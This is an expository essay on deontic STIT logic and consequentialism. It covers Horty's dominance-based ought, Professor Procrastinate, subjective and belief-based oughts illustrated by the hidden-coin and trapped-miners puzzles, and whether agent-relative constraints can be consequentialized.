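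McNamara notices that, because of the same problem, a set of histories with different values is not even at least as good as itself. For example, {10, 5} ≤ {10, 5} is false because 10 is greater than 5. He asks whether the openness of the future should imply that some actions are not as good as themselves. The problem arises because, within a state, we compare every result of one option with every result of the other, including good luck under tails with bad luck under heads. We can repair Nikolai's case by treating the machine as an agent with two options and no aims. This is legitimate only when the chance event is independent of the choice, so it wouldn't help the student.

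### How the two oughts are related

The principles about ability, conjunction and contradictory duties that hold for O[α]φ also hold for ⊙αφ. Duties of different agents can't contradict each other either. If α ought to see to φ and β ought to see to ¬φ, then α has an option that guarantees φ and β has one that guarantees ¬φ. By independence, some history belongs to both options, so φ would be both true and false on it.

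The claim that it ought to be that an agent does something neither implies nor follows from the claim that the agent ought to do it. It ought to be that Albert wins the medal, but he has no duty to win, because he can't guarantee it. Conversely, the gambler who can keep a certain 10 by declining to gamble ought to decline, but it is false that it ought to be that she declines, because gambling and winning is also one of the best outcomes.

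The two oughts never pull against each other, however. If ⊙αφ is true, O¬φ is false. The proof for finitely many histories is short:

1. Let h be a best history. It belongs to some option K of α and to some state S.
2. If K is optimal, then an optimal option contains a best history.
3. If K is not optimal, some optimal option K′ dominates it. (Dominance is transitive, so if we keep moving to a dominating option, we must end at an optimal one.)
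4. Every history in K′ ∩ S is then at least as good as h, and by independence K′ ∩ S contains at least one history. So K′, which is optimal, contains a best history.
5. If ⊙αφ is true, every optimal option guarantees φ. So φ is true on at least one best history, and O¬φ is false.

The result also holds when there are infinitely many histories. If O¬φ and ⊙αφ were both true, a threshold history for O¬φ would lie in an option that doesn't guarantee φ, and an option that does guarantee φ would dominate that option. The dominating option would then contain a history that makes φ true and is at least as good as the threshold, which O¬φ rules out.

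The same steps show why the gambler's case needed a tie for best history. If there is only one best history, it must lie in an optimal option. Whatever the agent ought to see to is then true on it, so ⊙αφ implies Oφ.

So a consequentialist who adopts Horty's definition will never have to say that someone has a duty to bring about what ought not to be. But this guarantee is modest, because an optimal option may contain the worst history as well as the best one.

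### When no option dominates

Ranking options by dominance can leave agents with no duty either way. Suppose Anne and Ben are each deciding whether to visit their aunt. For each of them, going is better if the other stays at home, and staying at home is better if the other goes. Neither option dominates the other, so both are optimal. Anne and Ben therefore have no duty to go or to stay, and neither has failed in a duty if the aunt gets no visitor.

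We need another standard to conclude that Ben ought to go, since Anne won't. McNamara reports that Horty also defines an "orthodox" act utilitarianism, on which we judge an option in light of what the other agents in fact do. It is then right for Ben to go on the histories on which Anne stays at home, and to stay at home on those on which she goes. But Ben can't settle what is right for him before he chooses, because it depends on a choice that Anne is making independently. McNamara suggests that the difference between the two standards may explain why people waver about such cases.

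Dominance can also settle part of a question. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum, Rick and Morty are organising a party and each can invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing:

| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick does nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever Morty does, Rick does better by inviting somebody than by doing nothing, but neither invitation dominates the other. So Rick ought to see to it that he invites A or B, although he has no duty to invite either one in particular.

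McNamara's main objection is that such gaps are everywhere. Suppose he has to keep an appointment and can get there only by car. At every junction, another driver could run a red light and kill him. Suppose also that arriving safely is worth 10, staying at home 0 and a fatal crash −100. Driving is better than staying at home in the states where the other drivers stop, and worse in the states where one of them doesn't. Driving therefore doesn't dominate staying at home, so on this account he has no duty to keep the appointment. The same argument applies to almost any duty that takes us out among other people, and McNamara concludes that the account yields "far too few dominance oughts".

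This seems right, and Horty can't reply that the driver lacks probabilities, because ordinary drivers have no precise ones and still know that they should turn up. McNamara accepts that dominance may be all we have when we have no idea what others will do, but usually we have some idea. Bentzen (2011) generalises Horty's ought to situations of trust, so that an action can be rational even when sure-thing reasoning doesn't support it. A driver who trusts others to stop at red lights might leave out the states in which they don't, and then driving dominates staying at home. But the value function doesn't determine whom the driver may trust, so the duty now depends on more than the ranking of histories.

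### Duties that come along with others

The account also produces too many duties. If every optimal option guarantees a result, the agent has a duty to bring it about, whether or not that result is the point of acting. If Albert ends up exhausted on both histories on which he pushes himself, he ought to see to it that he is exhausted. If Anne ought to post a letter, she also ought to see to it that she posts it or burns it, since posting it guarantees that. She would fulfil this second duty by burning the letter. Ramírez Abarca makes fulfilling a duty a precondition of praise, so odd duties like these could also affect judgements of responsibility.

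Both examples depend on the principle that if an agent ought to see to φ, and φ entails ψ, the agent ought to see to ψ. In *Inheritance*, Blumberg and Hawthorne find that one observation about "ought" casts doubt on this principle and another strongly supports it, and they argue that existing theories don't resolve the tension. Horty could not drop the principle for the impersonal ought without losing a step in the gambling objection. As McNamara points out, that objection moves from the best history, on which the gambler gambles and wins, to the conclusion that it ought to be that she gambles. Without the principle, we could accept that it ought to be that she gambles and wins without concluding that it ought to be that she gambles.

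Like the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, the account implies empty duties. If it is now settled that some children will starve, then according to the account each of us ought to see to it that they do. The principle that "ought" implies "can" does not rule out this duty, because every agent trivially "can" see to what is settled.

How much protection the principle offers depends on what "can" means. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, collect ten readings of the principle from the philosophical literature and express each as a formula. Their operator, "it ought to be the case for agent i that", is weaker than ⊙α, which replaces it in the table. The table's last column follows from Horty's truth condition.

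| What α ought to see to must be ... | What ⊙αφ must imply | True of Horty's ought? |
|---|---|---|
| logically possible | ¬⊙α¬φ | yes |
| actually possible | ◇φ | yes |
| within α's ability | ◇[α]φ | yes |
| violable | ◇¬φ | no |
| something α can refrain from | ◇[α]¬[α]φ | no |
| open either way (opportunity) | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | no |
| within α's ability and open either way | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | no |
| under α's control | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | no |
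| something that ought to be possible | ⊙α◇φ | yes |
| something that α ought to be able to do | ⊙α◇[α]φ | yes |

Some readings of "ought implies can" entail others. If duties require ability, they also require actual and logical possibility. The last two readings are meant for philosophers such as Jaakko Hintikka, who preferred a weaker, normative version of the principle. They hold trivially for Horty's ought, because what an agent is able to do at a moment is settled at that moment, and whatever is settled is a duty.

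All five failures come from settled facts or from a lack of control. Van Berkel and Lyon define a "weak deliberative" obligation by adding violability, so that the agent ought to see to φ and φ might still turn out false. This removes the duty concerning the starving children and makes the next three readings in the table true. Violability also implies the seemingly stronger condition that the agent can refrain from guaranteeing φ. If φ is false on some open history, the option that contains that history doesn't guarantee φ, so the agent refrains from guaranteeing φ by taking it.

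To build in control, they define a "strong deliberative" obligation, which the agent must be able to violate by guaranteeing that φ is false. They remark that this requirement is perhaps too strong, and a rescue case suggests that it is. Suppose that two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble, that either could save her alone, and that all that matters is whether she lives. For each lifeguard, going in dominates staying on the beach, because going in saves her if the other stays and makes no difference if the other goes. But neither can guarantee that she drowns, since the other might save her. If duties required control, the presence of a second lifeguard would release both of them.

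Requiring that a duty be violable does not exclude side effects. Albert could avoid exhaustion by coasting, and Anne could leave the letter on her desk, so becoming exhausted and removing the letter from the desk still count as duties. To exclude them, we would have to say which effects of an option count as reasons for taking it, and a value attached to a whole history does not identify those effects.

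Van Berkel and Lyon also note that we can obtain exactly the logic of Horty's ought without values, by giving each agent at each moment a non-empty set of ideal histories made up of complete options. The value function therefore explains why particular options are ideal, but the general laws of duty don't depend on it. The laws would be the same if someone picked the ideal options by consulting a legal code.

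### Professor Procrastinate

In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism implies contradictory requirements even in simple cases. Suppose it is best to open the window and shut the door. Then one ought to do each, so each act would have to be better than every alternative, including the other. Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if they exclude each other. Horty's options meet this requirement because he defines an agent's options at a moment so that no two share a history. But the difficulty returns when the two acts come at different times, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) recounts.

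The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in 1986. In the version retold by Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, the professor receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person for the job. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting the work off and never write the review, and then nobody will review the book. Let him answer the invitation at moment m and, if he accepts, decide at a later moment m₁ whether to write. With illustrative values:

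| History | What Procrastinate does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| q₂ | accepts and does not write it | 0 |
| q₃ | declines | 5 |

Actualists say Procrastinate should not accept, because the outcome would in fact be worse if he accepted than if he declined. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, points out that standard consequentialism implies this answer, since it compares what would result from an act with what would result from refraining. Possibilists say he should accept, because nothing prevents him from writing the review and accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

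Chung gives a plausible sentence for each side, "Procrastinate ought to accept and write" and "Procrastinate ought not to accept". These conflict if an agent who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. The principle holds for Horty's ought, because any option that guarantees both things guarantees each. An actualist who keeps both sentences must reject the principle and accept that Procrastinate can't do everything he ought to do, although he can do each of those things individually.

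At m, ⊙ gives Procrastinate no duty either way, which is neither side's answer. Accepting leaves 10 and 0 open and declining gives 5, so neither option dominates. He has a duty to write only after he has accepted. The numbers are the same as the gambler's, and the definition treats his later choice as if it were her coin toss. That can't be right, since he controls whether he writes and she doesn't control the coin.

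*Strategic Oughts* (2001), the last chapter of Horty's book, extends the account to periods of time. A strategy is a function that assigns to each moment one of the options available to the agent there. Horty defines dominance between strategies and bases an ought on it. If Procrastinate adopts the strategy of accepting at m and writing at m₁, only q₁ remains open, with value 10. Accepting and not writing yields 0, and any strategy of declining yields 5. Accepting and writing dominates the rest, so he ought to follow that strategy and therefore ought to accept. The gambler's case looked the same at m, but she has no later choice to make, so her strategies are just her two options and she still has no duty.

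This possibilist answer depends on counting "accept and write" as one of Procrastinate's strategies. An actualist would exclude it because Procrastinate won't carry it through. Of the remaining strategies, declining yields 5 and accepting without writing yields 0, so on this view he ought to decline. The dispute is then about which courses of action count as alternatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also identifies as the crux.

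The tree by itself supports the possibilist. Both q₁ and q₂ are open at m, so it is not yet true that Procrastinate would fail to write the review. The actualist needs a further fact about what he would freely do, which the branching histories and their values don't include. The two sides disagree only about cases in which he can write the review but won't. If he were unable to write it, q₁ would not be open, accepting would yield only 0, and everybody could agree that he ought to decline.

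An editor who knows Procrastinate well should still ask someone else, and may advise him to decline. The possibilist can agree, because good advice to somebody who is going to fail need not state what that person ought to do. It is harder for the possibilist to judge Procrastinate's conduct afterwards. On that view, if he accepts and never writes, he does what he ought to do at m and fails only at m₁, but if he declines, he fails at m. Yet declining leaves the editor time to find another reviewer. Both courses violate the strategic ought, which does not distinguish a failure that loses 5 units of value from one that loses 10.

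## Duties when the agent does not know the facts

Horty's definition of ⊙αφ refers to α's options and to the values of their histories, but not to what α knows. An agent can therefore have a duty to take an option without being able to tell which option it is. Horty and Eric Pacuit tried to correct this in 2017, and Horty tried again in 2019, using three puzzles about a hidden coin.

### Three bets on a hidden coin

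At moment m₁ Dolokhov puts a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and covers it with his hand. Nikolai then chooses, at m₂ if the coin is heads up and at m₃ if it is tails up. He can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline, with these values:

| Nikolai's choice | Coin heads up (m₂) | Coin tails up (m₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bets on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Declines | 5, 10 or 0 | the same |

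The puzzles differ only in the value of declining. In all of them, an agent knows that φ at m/h if φ is true at every moment-history pair that the agent cannot tell apart from m/h. Nikolai cannot tell m₂ from m₃, so to know that he has a duty, he must have it at both moments.

Suppose declining is worth 5. At m₂ only betting on heads is optimal, and at m₃ only betting on tails is. Nikolai doesn't know which bet he ought to place, but either one is a gamble. So "Nikolai ought to gamble" is true at both moments, and he knows it. Yet he may get nothing if he gambles, while declining guarantees 5. Horty introduced dominance partly to avoid a duty to gamble on a coin toss, but the duty returns here because the coin has already landed.

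Now let declining be worth 10. At each moment the winning bet is also worth 10, so it is optimal too, and Nikolai has no duty to decline. Yet it seems obvious that he should, since declining guarantees him as much as a winning bet. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) uses a version in which he can only bet on heads or decline. He then ought to decline if the coin is tails up but not if it is heads up, so he can't know whether he has a duty to decline.

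If declining is worth 0, only the winning bet is optimal at each moment. Nikolai ought to win, and he knows this. He can win in the causal sense, because one of his options guarantees it, but he cannot tell which option that is. The duty satisfies "ought implies can" as we have understood it so far, but it does not help him choose.

Under Horty's ought, Nikolai's duties depend on when Dolokhov puts down his coin. If Dolokhov put it down at the same moment as Nikolai placed his bet, heads and tails would be states for Nikolai, and Horty's ought would give sensible answers. Nikolai would have no duty to gamble in the first case, a duty to decline in the second, and a duty to gamble but not to win in the third. But Nikolai knows the same amount about the coin in both versions, so it is strange that his duties differ.

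### The trapped miners

The first puzzle has a famous relative, which Derek Parfit described in an unpublished paper of 1988 and Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made widely known in 2010. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or in shaft B, and the leader of the rescue team doesn't know which. A river is about to flood the mine. She has one huge sandbag and can block one shaft, but then all the water runs into the other and kills anybody in it. If she blocks neither, both shafts flood in part and one miner will probably die. Counting that probable death as certain, we can use the number of survivors as the value of each history:

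| Rescuer's choice | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks A | 10 | 0 |
| Blocks B | 0 | 10 |
| Blocks neither | 9 | 9 |

Most people think she ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in A, it seems she ought to block A, and if they are in B, that she ought to block B. They are in one or the other. So either she ought to block A or she ought to block B, which contradicts the first judgement.

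Many philosophers respond to the miners puzzle by restricting reasoning by cases. Others amend the premises, so that the agent ought to block shaft A only if she knows that the miners are in it. Ramírez Abarca thinks the argument confuses two senses of "ought". In the objective sense, which Horty uses, the reasoning by cases is correct and it is false that she ought to block neither shaft. In the subjective sense, it is false that she ought to block A, and also false that she ought to block B.

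Without a subjective ought, the miners case leads to the same conclusion as Nikolai's first puzzle. Only blocking the miners' shaft is optimal, so the rescuer knows that she ought to block a shaft but doesn't know which one. Ramírez Abarca calls this conclusion "slightly terrifying".

### Comparing kinds of action

According to Horty and Pacuit, the problem arises because each option belongs to a single moment. Betting on heads at m₂ and betting on heads at m₃ are therefore different options, and the model does not record that Nikolai would be doing the same thing in both. To fix this, they label each option with its action type, a kind of action that an agent can perform at different moments. They also require that an agent have the same action types available at moments the agent cannot tell apart.

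Horty then ranks the action types. One type is at least as good as another if performing it is at least as good as performing the other at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. The first type dominates the second if the second is not also at least as good as the first. The agent has an "epistemic" duty to see to φ if every undominated type guarantees φ at all those moments.

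This solves all three puzzles. When declining is worth 5, no type dominates another. Betting on heads does better than declining at m₂ and worse at m₃, and betting on tails also does better at one and worse at the other. Nikolai therefore has no duty either to gamble or to decline. When declining is worth 10, it dominates both bets, so he ought to decline and knows it. When declining is worth 0, both bets dominate it, so he ought to gamble. But neither bet dominates the other, so he has no duty to win.

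A drawback of the labels is that Horty and Pacuit need a second operator to express an agent's knowledge of what he is doing. In Horty's models ignorance is a relation between whole moments, so an agent knows only what is settled. Nikolai's bet is not settled until he places it, so under the model's ordinary knowledge operator he does not know that he is betting on heads while he does so.

Horty also compares types without dividing the histories into states, so playing heads no longer dominates playing tails in the earlier game with two simultaneous coins. Ramírez Abarca points out that Horty's epistemic ought no longer supports the sure-thing reasoning that his earlier ought was designed to capture.

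### Comparing options across situations

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca do without labels by making moment-history pairs the things an agent cannot tell apart. Nikolai can tell betting on heads from declining to bet, but he cannot tell betting on heads at m₂ from betting on heads at m₃, so he knows what he is doing without knowing how it will turn out.

Let K be one of α's options at m, and let m′ be a moment that α cannot tell apart from m. Write K(m′) for the set of histories through m′ that α cannot tell apart from those in K. For betting on heads at m₂, this set at m₃ contains the history on which Nikolai bets on heads and loses. Options are then ranked as follows:

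- K ⪯ˢ K′ if K(m′) ∩ S ≤ K′(m′) ∩ S for every such m′ and every state S at m′.
- K′ subjectively dominates K if K ⪯ˢ K′ is true and K′ ⪯ˢ K is false.

With finitely many options, α subjectively ought to see to φ if every option that is not subjectively dominated guarantees φ at m and at every other moment α takes to be possible. Options are now compared across the possible positions of the coin, whereas before they were compared across Dolokhov's simultaneous choices.

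Two conditions ensure that the agent always knows his subjective duties and can knowingly do whatever he subjectively ought to do. The first is that he knows nothing about the present choice beyond what his own option guarantees, so he can't know what others are choosing at the same moment. The second is that if he can't tell two moments apart, every history through one has a counterpart at the other.

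The verdicts on the puzzles are the same as Horty's. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) does list declining to bet among the optimal options in the third puzzle, but both bets dominate declining by the paper's own definition, and Ramírez Abarca's later treatment leaves declining off the list.

A proof by Ramírez Abarca explains this agreement. It shows that we can convert any of Horty's models with finitely many options into one without labels, in which corresponding formulas have the same truth values, provided we also leave out the comparison by states. The conversion makes two pairs indistinguishable if their moments were indistinguishable and the agent performs the same type of action at both, so the relation of ignorance now carries the information that was in the labels.

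Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. Nikolai has only a subjective duty to decline in the second puzzle, and only an objective duty to win in the third. But the two oughts never require opposite things. If another option subjectively dominates an objectively optimal one, it is at least as good at every moment the agent takes to be possible, including the actual one, so it is objectively optimal too. Since there are finitely many options, repeating this step leads to one that is optimal in both senses. If the two oughts required opposite things, that option would have to guarantee both φ and its opposite, which is impossible.

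This repair only partly solves the miners case, however. Blocking A yields 10 or 0, blocking B yields 0 or 10, and blocking neither yields 9 in both situations, so no option dominates another. The rescuer no longer has a duty to block a shaft, but she also has no duty to block neither. If she picks a shaft at random, she risks all ten lives for the chance to save one more, yet violates no subjective duty. The result would be the same if blocking neither saved eight miners, or only one, because one option dominates another only if blocking neither saves all ten or none.

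### Weighing the outcomes

In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add probabilities, which represent the agent's degrees of belief. The expected value of an option K at m is

EV(K) = Σ P(m′/h′ | α's information at m′/h′) × Value(h′),

where the sum runs over every history h′ in K(m′), for m itself and every moment m′ that α cannot tell apart from m. The agent has a belief-based duty to see to φ if every option with the highest expected value guarantees φ in all these situations.

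They illustrate this with a doctor who must decide whether to give a patient an anaesthetic before urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has recently eaten. The patient has eaten, but because of a mistake in the chart the doctor thinks it 90% likely that he has not. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if he has fasted and −1 if he has eaten, while withholding it is worth 0, so neither option subjectively dominates the other. The expected value of giving it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the doctor has a belief-based duty to give it, but objectively she ought to withhold it. A belief-based ought can therefore require the opposite of the objective one, which the subjective ought based on dominance cannot.

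If the miners are equally likely to be in A or B, blocking either one has an expected value of 5, and blocking neither has an expected value of 9. The rescuer ought to block neither, as most people initially judged. If she becomes more than 90% confident that the miners are in A, the expected value of blocking A rises above 9 and she ought to block it.

For Nikolai, even odds make each bet worth 5. The three repairs then compare with Horty's original ought like this:

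| Case | Objective ought | Action types, or dominance across situations | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining worth 5 | gamble | no duty either way | no duty either way |
| Declining worth 10 | no duty to decline | decline | decline |
| Declining worth 0 | win | gamble, but no duty to win | gamble, but no duty to win |
| Miners, neither saves 9 | block the right shaft | no duty either way | block neither |

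In the first row, the last two columns agree for different reasons. The options are incomparable under dominance but happen to have equal expected value. If Nikolai thinks heads is slightly more likely, he has a belief-based duty to bet on heads, but he still has no duty under dominance.

A less welcome feature of the formula is that the probabilities can vary with the agent's choice, because what an agent knows at a moment-history pair includes which option the agent is taking. Suppose that both options are worth 0 if the patient has eaten, and that if he has fasted, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. Giving it then subjectively dominates withholding it. But suppose the doctor also thinks the patient is 10% likely to have fasted if she gives the anaesthetic and 90% likely if she withholds it. The expected values are 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding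 it, so her belief-based duty is to withhold it.

This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Withholding the anaesthetic may be evidence that the patient has fasted, but it does not affect whether he has. Anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore use probabilities that do not vary with the choice. An option that dominates another then always has at least as high an expected value, so the belief-based ought no longer conflicts with the one based on subjective dominance, though the conflict with the objective ought remains.

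### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Suppose the water is higher, and blocking neither shaft would save four miners instead of nine. The ranking of outcomes is unchanged, with saving ten best, saving four next, and saving none worst. But at even odds, blocking either shaft has an expected value of 5, while blocking neither now has an expected value of only 4. The rescuer therefore no longer ought to leave both shafts open. She ought to block one, although it doesn't matter which.

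The two cases have the same options, the same order of outcomes and the same probabilities, so any rule that uses only these three things must give the same answer in both. Under one such rule, the rescuer makes the best outcome as probable as possible, so she blocks a shaft even when blocking neither would save nine. Under another, she always avoids the worst outcome, so she blocks neither even if that would save only one miner. Hardly anyone would choose to save one miner for certain over an even chance of saving all ten, though a cautious person may well prefer to save four for certain. Anyone who treats the one-miner case differently from the original is relying on more than the order of outcomes.

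The missing information is where the middle outcome falls between the worst and the best. Let x be the value of blocking neither, on the scale from 0 to 10, and let p be the probability that the miners are in A. Blocking neither has the highest expected value exactly when x is greater than both 10p and 10(1 − p). Changing x alone can therefore change which option has the highest expected value, while multiplying all the values by three or adding seven to each cannot.

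The earlier definitions of the impersonal ought and both dominance-based oughts needed only a rough idea of what the values measured, as long as the values put the histories in the right order. An expected-value duty also requires a defence of the distances between the values. It isn't obvious, for example, that a rescue that loses one miner is nine tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Someone who thinks that losing anybody is a disaster might put it at four tenths, and would then have to say that the rescuer ought to gamble.

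A consequentialist could obtain the distances from a ranking that orders prospects as well as histories. If saving nine for certain were exactly as good as a 90% chance of saving all ten and a 10% chance of saving none, x would have to be 9. This judgement is still impersonal, since it doesn't matter who is choosing, but it concerns which risks are worth taking, and the ranking of histories does not contain it.

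The probabilities need yet another source. Horty questions whether they are available, and Ramírez Abarca replies that they can be the agent's own degrees of belief. That makes them easier to obtain, but it also lets unreasonable beliefs create duties. A rescuer who is certain, on a hunch, that the miners are in A has a belief-based duty to block A. We might prefer to use the probabilities that her evidence supports. Either way, the probabilities depend on what she believes or what evidence she has. If a colleague saw the miners go into A, he ought to block A in the same situation where she ought to block neither. Their options and the impersonal values are the same, but their duties differ because he knows more.

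In choice under risk, where the agent knows only the probabilities of the possible outcomes, an impersonal ranking of histories does not settle what the agent ought to do.

### What the objective ought is still for

One might drop the objective ought altogether, because the rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft, yet if she is sensible she will knowingly violate this duty by blocking neither. Ramírez Abarca himself asks how much of an obligation there was if the agent could not knowingly comply with it.

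One argument for keeping the objective ought concerns inquiry. If the rescuer can reach the miners by radio, she will try to find out which shaft she ought to block. She already knows that her belief-based duty is to block neither, but that answer will not satisfy her. However, the values and probabilities give her a reason to call, even without an objective ought. If there is time, finding out first and then blocking the right shaft saves ten miners, while blocking neither now saves nine.

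Advice provides a better argument. The colleague who saw the miners can tell her, "You ought to block A." Her beliefs still favour blocking neither, so he isn't reporting what follows from them. Nor is he merely predicting what she will think once she has listened to him, since she can refuse to believe him and be wrong. Similarly, when the miners turn out to have been in A, she can say in hindsight that she ought to have blocked it, without implying that she chose unreasonably. Ignorance may excuse her, but an excuse presupposes that she failed to do what she ought to have done.

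Keeping the objective ought also requires nothing new, because it is a special case of the dominance-based subjective ought. If an agent can tell the present moment from every other and can tell her own options apart, she has only one situation to consider, and the subjective ranking of her options is the same as Horty's. The two oughts use a single value function and differ only because of what the agent doesn't know. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen used separate objective and subjective values in 2019 to prove that their axioms for both oughts were complete, but they add that this was a technical convenience for which they had no philosophical grounds.

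## Duties that no impersonal ranking yields

The mine rescuer and her colleague valued the outcomes in the same way but had different duties because they knew different things. Many people also believe that agents who know all the same facts can have different duties. To test such cases, we can set aside chance and ignorance by assuming that each option leaves open a single history, which the agent can foresee. For an agent who chooses alone, O[α]φ and Horty's ⊙αφ then give the same verdicts, and the agent ought to bring about the best history available.

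### Killing one person to prevent two killings

Suppose that β and γ are each about to kill somebody, and that α can stop them both only by killing an innocent third person. Most people think α must not do it. Philosophers call such a prohibition a constraint. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore says that a moral view includes a constraint against a type of act if it forbids an agent to perform an act of that type even to prevent two or more others from each performing a morally comparable one.

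Robert Nozick used such cases in 1974 against what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", which counts every violation of a right as a bad outcome in itself. Utilitarians might adopt this view because they have trouble with the judge who could avert a riot by convicting an innocent man. But the view does not give us the constraint. If α kills, one right is violated instead of two, so a person who wants as few violations as possible will tell α to kill.

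We can test whether another shared value function could do better by comparing α's choice with that of a bystander who sees α, β and γ each about to kill one person, and who can stop either α or both β and γ.

| History | What happens | Killed by α | Killed by β and γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | α kills one person, which stops β and γ | 1 | 0 |
| c₂ | α refrains | 0 | 2 |
| d₁ | the bystander stops β and γ | 1 | 0 |
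| d₂ | the bystander stops α | 0 | 2 |

The argument against a shared ranking has five steps:

1. α ought not to kill, so α ought to choose c₂.
2. If this duty comes from the value function, c₂ has a higher value than c₁.
3. The killers and their victims are the same on d₁ as on c₁, and the same on d₂ as on c₂. Since the value function doesn't depend on who is choosing, d₁ is worth as much as c₁, and d₂ as much as c₂.
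4. So d₂ has a higher value than d₁, and the bystander ought to stop α and let β and γ kill two people.
5. But the bystander has no such duty. If anything, she ought to stop the two killings.

Anyone who derives all duties from one shared ranking has to reject step 1, 3 or 5. Few people would reject step 5.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, gives a shorter version. Carl and Dana can each choose between two histories. Carl violates a right in one, and Dana violates a right in the other. If rights are constraints, Carl ought to choose the history in which Dana violates a right, and Dana ought to choose the one in which Carl does. No single ranking can yield both duties, because it would have to place each history above the other.

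The shorter version assumes that two agents can face exactly the same choice. Brown admits that a consequentialist could resist by considering only choices that agents could really face, and this reply would succeed in a stit model. Two histories divide at only one moment. If two agents could each choose between them at that moment, independence would add at least two more histories to the tree. The longer argument avoids this problem by comparing different pairs of histories, but it needs step 3 to connect them.

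A critic of step 3 might say that α kills on c₁ in order to stop two killings, and on d₁ for some other reason. If a preventive killing is worse than two ordinary ones, c₂ is better than c₁ and d₁ is better than d₂, which is what we wanted. But we can give α the same aim in both cases. Suppose that on d₁ α kills in order to stop β and γ, not having noticed that the bystander is already stopping them. To get both verdicts right, the value function must now rank a killing that stops two others as worse than a killing with the same aim that achieves nothing. It's hard to see why the pointless killing would be less bad.

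Some philosophers still think that a single ranking can account for constraints. Kieran Setiya claims that a form of agent-neutral consequentialism can capture them, though Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that it misses some of their features. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, questions the usual contrast between agent-neutral consequentialism and agent-relative deontology, arguing that some versions of deontology, the family of views that usually includes constraints, are themselves agent-neutral.

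### Rejecting the constraint, or rejecting the shared ranking

A consequentialist can deny that α has the duty in step 1. Samuel Scheffler asked in 1982 how it could be rational to forbid an act that would reduce the number of equally objectionable acts. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note that some consequentialists are radical reformers who think common sense is mistaken about constraints, while many other moral theorists treat our intuitions about such cases as key evidence.

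This reply is consistent, and it leaves the shared ranking intact. But α's victim can answer Scheffler by objecting to what α would be doing to her, without claiming that her death would be worse for the world than the deaths of two other people. Her objection is a reason for α not to kill her, whatever the total number of killings. If it is sound, α has a duty that the value function does not capture.

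The other reply is to keep the constraint and give each agent a separate ranking. Amartya Sen defended rankings that vary with the evaluator in the early 1980s, and James Dreier and Portmore developed the idea into a general method called "consequentializing". In a passage Brown quotes, Dreier says to take whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences.

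For example, if each agent counts a killing of their own as −3 and a killing by anybody else as −1, both verdicts become right. For α, c₁ is worth −3 and c₂ is worth −2, so α ought to refrain. For the bystander, d₁ is worth −1 and d₂ is worth −2, so she ought to stop the two killings.

These weights would still let α kill one person to stop four other killers. To get an absolute prohibition, Dreier gives the forbidden act a weight that takes priority over everything else. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute constraint against lying roughly tells each agent to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Telling one lie is then as bad as telling two, so the constraint gives no guidance to someone who can't avoid lying at least once.

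The rankings may also have to vary over time. Suppose α can prevent herself from killing two people tomorrow only by killing one today. With the weights above, killing today has a badness of 3 and waiting has a badness of 6, so she ought to kill today. If the constraint applies here too, α's ranking today must give extra weight to what she does today.

With a separate value function for each agent, the consequentializer can still derive duties by Horty's method, but the ranking is no longer impersonal, because α's values no longer measure how good a history is. Suppose we also keep an impersonal ranking on which fewer killings are better. Then c₁ is the best history open to α, so it ought to be that α kills, even though α ought not to kill by α's own value function. This can't happen when both oughts use the same value function, since an agent then never has a duty to bring about what ought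 not to be.

Brown considers a way to avoid this conclusion. Two runners in a race have the same goal, to win, even though only one of them can. Perhaps everyone likewise ought to maximise the same thing, the good relative to the agent. To make this precise, Brown ranks history-agent pairs instead of histories. But α only compares pairs that contain α. Whether c₁-for-α ranks above or below d₂-for-the-bystander makes no difference to anybody's duty, so many different rankings fit the same duties. Brown concludes that on such views there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise.

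*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) defends a rival view, "de se consequentialism", on which agent-neutral consequentialism is consistent with constraints. On this view, we assess states in a first-personal guise, and nonconsequentialists who accept constraints must do so too. This may well be right about constraints, but the description of a history includes the fact that α kills somebody and not the fact that α is me. A value that depends on the guise is therefore not a value of the history alone, even if the theory is called agent-neutral.

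It is also unclear where the agent-relative numbers come from. We chose −3 and −1 because we already believed that α must not kill. Brown shows how general this procedure is by proving that a theory's verdicts come from exactly one complete shared ranking if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Any two agents who choose from the same outcomes may choose the same ones.
- Every choice includes at least one permissible outcome.
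- If x is permissible and y is wrong in some choice that includes both, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

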